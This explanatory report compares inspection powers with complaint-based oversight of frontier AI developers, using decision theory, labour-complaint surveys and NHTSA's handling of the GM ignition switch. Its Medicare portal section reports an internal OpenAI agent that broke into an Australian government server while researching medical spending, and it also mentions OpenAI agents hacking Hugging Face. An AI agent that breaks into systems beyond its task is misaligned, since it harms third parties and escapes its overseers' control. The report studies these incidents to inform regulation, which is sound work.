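# Inspection powers and complaint-based oversight of AI developers

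## Two ways a regulator learns about a company

Laws give regulators two broad ways to learn about the companies they oversee. Some laws let officials investigate on their own initiative by demanding records, questioning staff and testing products. Others leave officials to wait until a customer, competitor or employee reports a problem. Political scientists call these "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. Lawmakers are now deciding how much of each to apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

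An official who inspects an AI developer might read its internal test results a month before a new model is released, see that the model helps attackers break into computer networks, and still have time to ask for a fix. A second official, who relies on complaints, might learn of the same weakness only after an attacker has used the model against a hospital. The second official learns too late to prevent that attack, but knows that the weakness causes harm in actual use, which the first could only guess.

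American state officials have mostly had to work with information from outside the companies they oversee. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a multistate letter about an OpenAI agent that had spent days hacking the AI company Hugging Face. The letter cites Reuters, Tom's Hardware and Hugging Face's own interim report for the facts. Two months earlier Florida had sued OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If the accusation is true, people inside OpenAI knew of the danger before the state did.

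The European Union has set up both routes at once. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent them formal demands for information the same month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

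### From passive to active

The most passive way for a regulator to learn about a company is through a *complaint*, a report from someone outside the regulator that the company has broken a rule or caused harm. The complainant decides whether to write, when, and about what. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported the claim, which OpenAI disputes. People who work with AI providers can also complain anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A *petition* is a formal request that a regulator open an investigation or take a named action. The regulator must answer it, but the petitioner still picks the subject.

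*Mandatory self-reporting* requires a company to give the regulator information about itself. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to submit quarterly confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal deployment, meaning their use of their own models inside the company. Few people outside the company could supply that information, but the company chooses what to include and how to word it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that incident reports capture failures but not the operations that came before them.

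In an *audit*, an outside party examines the company against a stated standard. The company often chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks what the standard lists, which may not be what an official would have asked about.

An *inspection power* lets an official seek information from a company herself. A statute allows her to demand records, question staff, test products or enter premises, and the company faces a penalty if it refuses. The lightest such tool is the request for information, a written demand for documents or answers. Whether the company must comply depends on the request's legal basis.

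*Supervision*, the more active way, is continuing oversight of named companies by officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces it to banking, where supervisors review internal documents, interview employees at all levels and evaluate new products before they go to market. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, large banks file daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and officials look more closely at a few subjects or wherever a report seems inadequate. Some supervisors keep a desk inside the company, but the essay treats that as a practical detail, less important than their power to ask for anything they think relevant.

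Passive and active oversight differ in who chooses the subject. In practice regulators use the tools together, since a complaint often gives an official a reason to demand records. The AI Act reflects this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four outside channels under the Act (alerts from a scientific panel, whistleblower reports, citizens' complaints, and complaints from companies that build on someone else's model) alongside the authorities' own investigative powers.

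### What counts as better informed

A regulator uses what it learns about a company to decide whether to open an investigation, order a fix, delay a release, impose a fine or write a new rule. Wills's similar list of a supervisor's options runs from informal guidance to revoking a licence. What the regulator needs to know, and when, depends on the decision. A fine may have to survive in court, so officials need proof about one company, but they can usually wait for it. An order to delay a release has to come before the release, so they need the information by then. A new rule covers a whole industry, so they also need to know about companies that nobody has complained about.

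Four tests cover these needs:

- Coverage: of all the serious faults that exist, what share does the regulator know of?
- Accuracy: of the things the regulator believes, what share is true?
- Timing: does it learn of a fault before the harm or after?
- Use: does the information change the decision?

Coverage is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody has a list of the faults that the regulator missed. AI regulators probably miss many. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most shared information about developers' practices comes from what developers deliberately disclose. The problem is worse for models that are used only inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

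There is also a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. An agency that believes every complaint will learn of more real faults but will accept many mistaken complaints as true.

### Putting a number on it

Decision theory combines the four tests in one quantity:

Value of information = expected loss when deciding without the information − expected loss when deciding with it

In symbols, with *a* for the action, *s* for the true state of affairs, *x* for what the source reveals and *L* for the loss:

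V = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − Eₓ{ minₐ E[L(a, s) | x] }

The minimum stands inside the second expectation because the regulator sees *x* first and then picks the best action for it.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let a developer release a model, and one model in ten has a serious fault. Releasing a faulty model causes $100 million in harm. Delaying a release costs $20 million and gives the developer time to remove any fault. With no other information, the regulator allows the release, because the expected loss from release is 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million, compared with $20 million from delay.

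If officials can read the developer's internal test records and correctly judge 80% of both faulty and sound models, they will flag 8 of the 10 faulty models and 18 of the 90 sound ones, or 26 out of 100. A flagged model has an 8-in-26 chance of being faulty, or 31%, so releasing it would bring an expected loss of 31, and the officials delay it. They allow the release of the other 74, including 2 faulty ones. The expected loss per model falls from 10 to 0.26 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 7.2, so the records are worth 2.8.

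If the officials were right only 60% of the time, the records would have no value. The officials would flag 42 models, of which 6 would be faulty, so a flagged model would have a one in seven chance of a fault. The average loss from releasing it would be about 14, less than the 20 from a delay, so the officials would allow the release anyway.

Complaints arrive later but may be more reliable. Suppose victims truthfully report every faulty model once half the harm has happened, and the regulator then orders a withdrawal at a cost of 20. A faulty model then causes a loss of 50 + 20 = 70 instead of 100. The expected loss is 7 and the complaints are worth 3, slightly more than the test records.

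| What the regulator has | Expected loss per model | Value of the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the one-in-ten rate | 10 | – |
| Test records, right 60% of the time | 10 | 0 |
| Complaints about half of the faults | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Test records, right 80% of the time | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Complaints about every fault | 7 | 3 |
| The 80% records and complaints about every fault | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Perfect knowledge before release | 2 | 8 |

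These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the order of records and complaints. If all the harm came at once, for instance, complaints would be worth nothing for this decision. The calculation uses all four tests. Coverage is the 8 faults caught out of 10, accuracy is the 8 true flags out of 26, timing is the half of the harm that a complaint comes too late to stop, and failure on use reduces the 60% records to zero. Having both sources is worth 3.4, well below 2.8 + 3, because they catch some of the same faults.

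### Blackwell's result

No row in the table has a negative value, and a theorem explains why. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of information more informative than another if, for every decision, any expected loss attainable with the second source is also attainable with the first. He proved that this holds whenever someone with the first source could imitate the second by adding random error. For cases with only two possible states, such as faulty and sound, he also proved the converse. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a requirement that the experiments have a finite number of outcomes.

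A degraded copy of this kind is called a "garbling". The two sets of test records above are an example, with the same 80% and 60% signals as QuantEcon's economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*. Reversing the 80% verdict at random one time in three produces a verdict that is right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the time. Nobody can recover the better verdict from the worse one. More information cannot hurt an ideal decision maker, who can always ignore the extra.

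Blackwell's ranking leaves many pairs of sources unranked, and inspection and complaints are very likely such a pair. Users run into faults that the developer's tests missed, while internal records contain near misses that never hurt anyone and that nobody outside could report. Neither source is a garbled copy of the other, so which is worth more depends on the decision and the costs. The theorem does support giving an ideal regulator both sources.

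Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) note in *Value of Partial Information* that Blackwell's analysis applies to people who maximise expected utility and know the information structure. For a regulator, knowing the information structure means knowing how often each source raises true and false alarms. Officials new to AI have little experience to estimate those rates from. Even if they had more, regulation would violate three other assumptions of Blackwell's analysis.

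The example above assumes, among other things, that information is free, but inspections require staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the EU's powers began. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* reports that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or at least 120 in all. If inspection in the example cost 3 per model, it would leave the public worse off than no inspection. Complaints seem to cost less, although officials still have to read and check them, and the victims have already been harmed by the time the regulator learns of the problem.

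Another assumption is that companies do not react to being watched. Blackwell's decision maker plays against nature, which does not change its behaviour when observed. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes a game in which the player who moves second loses by learning more before she moves, because the first player then plays differently. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, extra information cannot hurt the player who gets it. But *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that in other games it can hurt some or even all players. The game between a regulator and a developer is not zero-sum, because both lose from a disaster.

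*In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) contains the closest model to a regulator's position. In that model, a person who gathers facts before hearing from someone better informed can end up worse off, because the facts change what the better-informed person is willing to reveal. A developer might likewise write less down once officials can demand its records. The paper proves that such a loss is possible, but evidence is needed to show how often it happens to real regulators.

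The formula's last assumption is that the regulator takes the best action after every signal, but real officials may lack the legal power, staff or nerve to do so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 several civil-society groups urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's information requests with the Act's stronger steps, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Even good answers to those requests are useful only if they lead an official to act differently.

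Active oversight may make this worse. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* favours supervision but concedes that it tends to increase capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the interests of the companies it oversees. Officials who spend years with a company's staff, and may hope to work there, could do less about problems even if they know more about them than any complainant.

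### Why a fair comparison is hard

Comparing accidents in industries with and without inspectors can be a misleading way to judge the two routes, because lawmakers do not assign inspectors at random. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues for supervision only where no other form of regulation can do the job and the stakes justify giving officials so much discretion. To the extent that lawmakers think the same way, inspectors end up in the most dangerous industries, and a raw comparison makes them look less effective than they are.

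*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* finds full continuous supervision only in nuclear power and finance, which combine high stakes with few entities to supervise: 54 nuclear plants in the United States and the same eight bank holding companies. It also warns against assuming that these regimes exist for good reasons. Nuclear accidents frighten the public, and that fear alone may explain why some of the inspectors are there.

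Accident counts mislead within a single industry too. Even if the regulator has learned nothing, accidents can fall because engineering improves, companies fear lawsuits, or managers take more care with an inspector in the building. That extra care is a real benefit of inspection, but it comes from deterrence rather than better-informed decisions. Disasters are also rare enough that a regulator who knew almost nothing could go many years without one. Counts of recorded faults mislead in the opposite direction, because officials who look harder find more faults, which makes their industry look worse.

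Researchers can learn more when chance or a fixed rule decided which companies were inspected, because the uninspected companies then make a fair comparison group. Inquiries after disasters also help when investigators can establish what the regulator knew beforehand, how it knew, and what it did about it.

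## How a complaint reaches a regulator, and what is lost on the way

A regulator learns of a fault through a complaint only if someone outside the agency notices the fault, traces it to the company responsible, decides to report it and finds the right agency. Officials there must then take up the complaint, investigate it and establish what happened.

The chance that the regulator learns of a given fault is therefore a product:

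P(regulator learns) = P(someone notices) × P(traces it) × P(reports it) × P(finds the right agency) × P(complaint survives triage) × P(investigation confirms it)

Each factor is the chance of getting through that step for a fault that got through all the earlier ones. Triage means sorting incoming complaints into those that officials pursue and those they drop. Even moderate losses multiply quickly over six steps:

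| Chance of getting through each step | Share of faults the regulator learns of |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

The weakest step matters most. Suppose five steps each work 90% of the time and the remaining one works 5% of the time. The regulator then learns of about 3% of faults. Making the five good steps perfect would raise that share only to 5%, while getting the weak step to work 50% of the time would raise it to about 30%.

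This formula covers a single potential complainant, but many faults have several witnesses, and the regulator needs to hear from only one of them. If *n* people witness a fault and each independently has a chance *q* of bringing it to the regulator, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1.4%, that chance is 13% for 10 witnesses, 51% for 50 and 94% for 200.

Witnesses are rarely independent, though. The staff of one shop fear the same manager, and if a fault leaves no sign outside the company, a million customers will all fail to notice it. A better formula puts the shared obstacle in front:

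P = c × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

Here *c* is the chance that the fault leaves any sign its potential witnesses could see. *P* cannot exceed *c*, however many witnesses there are.

### What workers do when an employer breaks the law

In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) used a survey of American retail and food-service workers to measure labour law violations and how workers responded. They found that 38% of workers had experienced a violation and 31% a serious one, involving the minimum wage, overtime or payment for all hours worked. Of the workers who had experienced a violation, 26.5% complained to someone and 1.4% reported it to a state or federal agency.

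| Stage | Number per 1,000 workers |
| --- | --- |
| Had a violation | 380 |
| Complained to anyone | 101 |
| Complained to a state or federal agency | 5 |

Much of the loss happens after a worker has decided to complain. About one affected worker in four complained, but only about one in nineteen of those who complained went to the government. Most of the rest told management. Some managers presumably fixed the problem, so those workers did not need an agency. The agency still learned nothing about the employer or about other staff in the same position.

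Researchers can count unreported violations by asking workers about their conditions rather than whether their employer broke the law. *Compliance and the Complaint Gap* (Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2024) used this method to survey 980 workers at 98 of California's largest service-sector firms between January and March 2024, along with 74 similar people who had recently become unemployed. The researchers asked about hours, pay, leave and breaks, then compared the answers with the legal requirements. Their count therefore includes violations that the workers had not recognised, which a complaint system loses at the first step.

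By this method, 91% of the California workers had experienced at least one violation in the past year. That is higher than the 38% in the other survey, probably because the California figure includes violations of the state's rules on sick leave, rest breaks and meal breaks. For pay rules alone, it was 46%.

The researchers then asked affected workers whether they had complained to anyone, including co-workers, managers, union representatives and agencies. Setyan Law (2024), a law firm that summarised the results, reports that 23% had complained to someone and around 2% had complained to local, state or federal authorities. The firm describes the 23% as formal complaints, although complaining to a co-worker was enough to count. Both figures are close to those from the retail and food-service survey, but the two research teams overlap, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

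Both surveys depend on workers' own accounts, and employers' records might contradict some of them. Many of the violations were small. For example, three in ten of the California workers had to pay for their uniform, and few people would report that to a government agency, so the reporting rate for grave harms could be much higher than 1.4%.

Weil and colleagues link the gap between violations and complaints to workers' fear of retaliation. The California results suggest that the fear is reasonable. About a third of the workers who used the paid sick leave guaranteed by state law said they suffered for it. Managers cut the hours of 18%, gave 13% a worse schedule and disciplined 11% in other ways. Schneider and colleagues add that workers may not know their rights or where to complain, or may doubt that anything will change. There is also a free-rider problem, because the person who complains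 takes the whole risk while every colleague shares the benefit. Even a worker who is not afraid may therefore wait for someone else to go first.

Weil and colleagues find that unionisation is associated with an eight-fold increase in the rate of complaints to the government, though that would raise a rate of 1.4% to only about 11%. A union can help at several steps, by explaining the law to its members, finding the right agency and defending anyone the employer punishes. But unionised workplaces may also differ from others in ways that affect complaints, so the union may not cause all of the increase.

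### Complaint counts as a guide to where the problems are

If the same 1.4% of violations were reported in every industry, an official could estimate the number of violations in each one by multiplying its complaints by about 70. The low reporting rate would then do little to distort her view of how many violations there were and where they occurred.

*Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared complaints with compliance under two American laws, the Fair Labor Standards Act, which covers pay, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Complaint rates varied a great deal between industries, but compliance explained a relatively small percentage of complaint activity. The paper therefore questions how well agencies that rely on complaints use their investigators. Such agencies will often send investigators to places where workers are more willing to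 complain instead of places where workers are treated worse.

Officials then drop more complaints at triage. GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act*, a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Department of Labor declined to pursue about 20% of pay complaints from 2014 to 2019, though the rate varied widely by region. Applied to the survey figures, the overall rate would leave about 4 complaints for every 380 workers with violations. Nothing is lost when officials drop groundless complaints, but the department did not systematically track its reasons for declining, so nobody can say how many of the declined complaints were sound.

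Even when the department accepts a complaint, it may not learn much from it. GAO says the department handles these cases mainly by on-site investigation or by conciliation, in which officials seek a settlement between employer and worker by phone. A phone call can recover one person's wages but is much less likely to reveal that the employer treats forty other people the same way.

### Faults that only employees can see

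Pay disputes are fairly easy for a complaint system to handle because the victim is present when the harm happens and knows who the employer is, but neither is true of many faults in AI systems.

The worst gap concerns internal deployment. When a company releases a model, outsiders can learn about it from users' reports, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that outsiders have none of these sources for a model used only internally. In the formula above, c is close to zero for everyone outside the company.

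These internal models are no safer than public ones. According to the same paper, developers often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request. They may also give internal systems permissions that customers' chatbots lack, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. The paper calls the problem circular, because regulators can't oversee developers without information that only oversight could compel them to disclose. It gives the example of a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which officials could request a developer's code, data and model weights but would first have to know which company to investigate.

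That leaves employees as the likely witnesses, and there may be very few of them. If 20 people inside a developer know about a fault, and each is as likely to go to the government as a shop worker with a pay complaint, there is a 25% chance that at least one of them will. If only 5 people know, the chance is 7%. AI staff may well behave differently from shop workers. They can probably find another job more easily, and the harm they fear may be much greater than a lost hour's pay, but many of them own shares in the company whose reputation they would damage. Whatever their rate of complaint, a company can reduce the number of witnesses by telling fewer people about the fault.

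Harm from a released model is easier to notice but hard to trace. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Harm can also be spread too thinly for any victim to recognise. If a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice than a doctor would, each bad result looks like bad luck, and only someone who can compare thousands of conversations, usually the developer, will see the pattern.

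### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not know about it for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and it retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

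| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
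| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies have the news | 92 |

A victim has to notice an intrusion before complaining about it, and no Australian official had noticed the one into the government's health portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had not detected the breach. Even if officials had noticed it, they would still have needed to work out that the intruder was an AI agent and that it belonged to OpenAI.

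OpenAI was also slow to notice the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company found it while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs for misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which brought the company bad publicity. Without that attack, it might have found the Medicare breach much later or not at all.

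OpenAI knew about the breach for 29 days before Australia did, and nothing required it to give notice sooner. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news article, adds that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

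The message then had to reach the right agency and get through triage. OpenAI sent it, describing a "security vulnerability", to an inbox that Services Australia kept for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email after almost 36 hours. They took until the following Tuesday to confirm that the flaw was real. The news took several more days to reach the people who could decide what to do about OpenAI. Services Australia could repair a website, but it was not responsible for supervising AI developers.

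HeadTopics also reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not begun an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then the breach was international news. If the account is right, a body that waits for complaints can fail to act even on a widely known breach.

The Medicare case had mild effects, which ministers themselves called minor, but it is a useful test of the complaint route because the delays were long at nearly every stage and had different causes. Better monitoring of government websites would have shortened the first 54 days, a duty to report the next 29, and a better inbox only the last few. Even with a faster channel for tips, the government would not have learned anything before OpenAI did. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a committee of both main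 parties responded by recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies.

### Who can complain about an AI developer

American consumer law offers the most general route for complaints. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI over its model GPT-4. That July, newspapers reported that the commission had opened an investigation and sent the company a 20-page demand for records. The complaint may have prompted the investigation, but the timing does not prove it, since ChatGPT was already under heavy public scrutiny and officials could have acted without the complaint.

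In that demand, the commission asked OpenAI about complaints the company had received that its products made false or harmful statements about people. Chatbot users, like workers in a shop, tend to complain to the company first, so a regulator that wants to see those complaints may have to demand them.

*Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, gives downstream providers the right to complain to the European Commission's AI Office that a model's developer has infringed the Act. Downstream providers are companies that build products on someone else's model. The complaint must name a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the complainant thinks the developer infringed them. It can include evidence the complainant gathered itself.

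These companies are well placed to notice faults because they see a model working on real tasks every day. They also know whose model they bought, so they avoid the tracing problem. The weak point is probably the decision to report, since a firm whose product depends on one developer's model may hesitate to accuse that developer, much as an employee hesitates to accuse an employer. The article also sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the regulator to open an investigation.

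Article 90 of the same Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules. An alert should fare better at triage than a letter from the public, because panel members know the field and have to give reasons. Alerts help less with noticing problems, because panel members do not work inside the developers and may miss the same internal faults as other outsiders.

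The employee channel is the important one for those faults. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who discloses information about catastrophic risks or violations of the statute. Such an employee can sue the company and ask a court for an injunction (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Developers must also set up an internal channel for concerns and tell covered employees about their rights.

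The statute defines "covered employee" narrowly, as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers such a risk by accident appears to have no protection. The subject matter is also narrow, because the law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. An employee who wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare breach could not easily have claimed that it came near either figure. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

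People outside the company have even less recourse under SB 53. Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for failing to comply, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A member of the public who believes that a developer has broken the law can tell the attorney general, who decides whether to sue.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards in such cases, to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said the company appeared not to have put those safeguards in place before release. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s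 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure this ability. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

The group could build its case from documents that OpenAI had published and argue about what they meant, but it could not examine the tests or question the experts. The dispute depends partly on whether the experts' conclusion was right, and only someone with the power to demand the test records could settle that. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the complainants could not find out whether their claim had passed the initial screening.

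### What outsiders know

Complaints are still useful because they cost the regulator little and contain information that inspectors would struggle to collect. A waitress knows whether she got her break last Tuesday, while an inspector would have to be in the restaurant on every shift to find out. Similarly, a company that uses a language model to answer tenants' questions about their leases may see it fail in ways that the developer never thought to test.

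Complaints work best when many people can see the same fault. If 10,000 users notice that a chatbot encourages people to stop taking their medicine, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a report to the regulator, at least one report will almost certainly arrive. If the only witnesses are five engineers, the same reporting rate gives about a 0.5% chance that any report arrives.

People also complain about harm whether or not a rule forbids it, while an inspector with a checklist tends to look for what is on the list. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law. An official checking OpenAI's compliance in June might therefore have found nothing to object to. OpenAI's email was an unusual tip because it came from the company at fault, but it arrived through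 an inbox for the public and exposed a gap in the law. By November the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed, including a new AI safety regulator.

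## Regulators that rely on complaints and petitions: cars, nuclear plants and pollution

Pay complaints show how much information can fail to reach a regulator, but regulators can also miss problems that people do report. American car-safety officials failed to identify a deadly fault in General Motors cars despite receiving complaints about it for more than ten years. The US nuclear regulator must answer public petitions but denies most of them. In China, however, volunteers' social media complaints about polluting factories cut those factories' violations by more than half.

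### Defects in cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. No official approves a new model before it goes on sale, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly looks for defects in cars already on the road. If its Office of Defects Investigation finds one, the agency can require a recall. According to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the defects office had 13 people looking for possible defects, 20 investigating them and 8 overseeing recalls.

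The office relies mainly on drivers' complaints. Anyone can also file a defect petition, which NHTSA must grant or deny within 120 days, publishing its reasons if it denies the petition. A law passed in 2000 led NHTSA to also require quarterly "early warning" data from manufacturers. This data includes all claims that a vehicle killed or injured someone, technical reports from the field, and counts of warranty claims and customer complaints.

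Nearly 78,000 complaints arrived in 2014, about 330 per working day, and one employee screened them all. Other duties took up half his time, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. He passed roughly 10% to eight colleagues for a closer look and set the rest aside.

Drivers know that something went wrong with their car but often not what caused it. The screener estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong part and that about 25% contained too little information to show whether there was a safety problem. NHTSA's online form made this worse by asking drivers to choose from 18 categories of parts without defining them and by not letting them attach photographs or police reports.

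Manufacturers have engineers who can diagnose a fault, so their data should have filled the gap. But they had to sort faults into 24 broad codes, and an average car may have more than 15,000 components. NHTSA staff told the auditors that a fault in an air bag component inside a seat could go under air bags, seats or electrical system. They also said some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire".

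NHTSA had the legal power to inspect manufacturers' records and check the data, but officials said the agency had never used it. The office's director said it relied on the "honor system". Staff could also request the documents behind the numbers, but these requests fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to 4 a year in 2010–2014. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff phoned the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014.

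The office also ran statistical tests on the data but didn't consistently work out what results to expect if there were no defects. It therefore couldn't tell a real warning from chance variation, and it lacked the error rates that Blackwell's result assumes are known.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars because their ignition switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" while someone was driving, shutting down the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The recall grew to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and the auditors put the toll at more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries.

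NHTSA had received evidence of the fault since 2003:

| Date | What NHTSA had | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion driver reports that the engine shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour | NHTSA's contractors file the complaint under "unknown or other" and headlight switches |
| March 2005 | A GM employee describes the same fault in a Chevrolet Cobalt | GM files the report under engine and engine cooling |
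| June 2005 | A Cobalt owner sends NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, which blames the ignition switch | NHTSA does not investigate the switch |
| June 2007 | GM hands over a state trooper's report on a fatal Cobalt crash, which names the switch as a possible reason the air bags failed | Two NHTSA employees review the report and do not record the link |
| November 2007 | The office considers a proposal to investigate air bags in the Cobalt and Ion | It declines and does not document why |
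| 2008 | One screener is monitoring the issue | The screener leaves, and the division chief does not reassign the work |
| 2011 | Among 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems, the Cobalt ranks second for injury incidents and fourth for fatal ones | The office still does not investigate |
| February 2014 | GM notifies NHTSA of the recall | |

The Cobalt owner described the problem clearly in her letter: "Even with the slightest touch, the car will shut off while in motion." The trooper's report was even clearer, because it connected the switch to the air bags. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignition switches turning off on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. Someone outside the agency had therefore identified the likely cause of a fatal crash, partly from the agency's own files, and reported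 it seven years before the recall.

NHTSA's staff had the same files and more. An air bag investigator, one of the two employees who reviewed the crash, noted that the car's data recorder showed the ignition in "accessory" but blamed the air bags' failure on the long delay between the car's first and last impacts. Officials told the auditors that at the time they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy. Three screeners assigned to air bag incidents had no training in air bags.

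The drivers' complaints could not have revealed the whole danger. A driver could feel the engine stop when her knee touched the keys, but she had no way to see that the air bags had stopped working too. Crash investigators, who could see that air bags had failed, did not necessarily know that drivers had been complaining about the switch. It was NHTSA's job to connect the complaints with the air bag failures.

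The case was harder than it looks in hindsight. NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models between January 2003 and February 2014, but these covered every kind of fault, and only 72 mentioned an injury and 3 a death. Some of the relevant complaints were too vague to help, such as one from June 2005 that said a Cobalt's air bags had not deployed in an accident but did not say where the car was hit. The auditors also did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew. Even so, the trooper's report needed little interpretation.

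By the tests of a better-informed regulator, NHTSA did well on coverage and timing, because it heard about this fault early. It did badly on accuracy, because its contractors and GM put the evidence in the wrong categories. It did worse on use, because for ten years it kept deciding to do nothing about the fault. More complaints would have added to the workload of one man who was already reading one every 44 seconds.

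NHTSA promised to improve after the audit. Consumerist's *Another Report Finds NHTSA Failed To Hold Automakers Responsible For Defects* (2015) reports that the agency's head, Mark Rosekind, accepted the findings and had already begun introducing new training and standards for reviewing complaints. The trade publication Just Auto credited him with using powers against the air bag maker Takata and the carmaker Fiat Chrysler that the agency had rarely or never used before.

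NHTSA's record gives reason to doubt that promises of this kind last. The DOT Office of Inspector General told the Senate that it had reviewed NHTSA's defects work in 2002, 2004 and 2011. It had marked all ten of its 2011 recommendations as complete by the end of April 2015, yet its follow-up audit was titled *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation*.

### Compulsory crash reports

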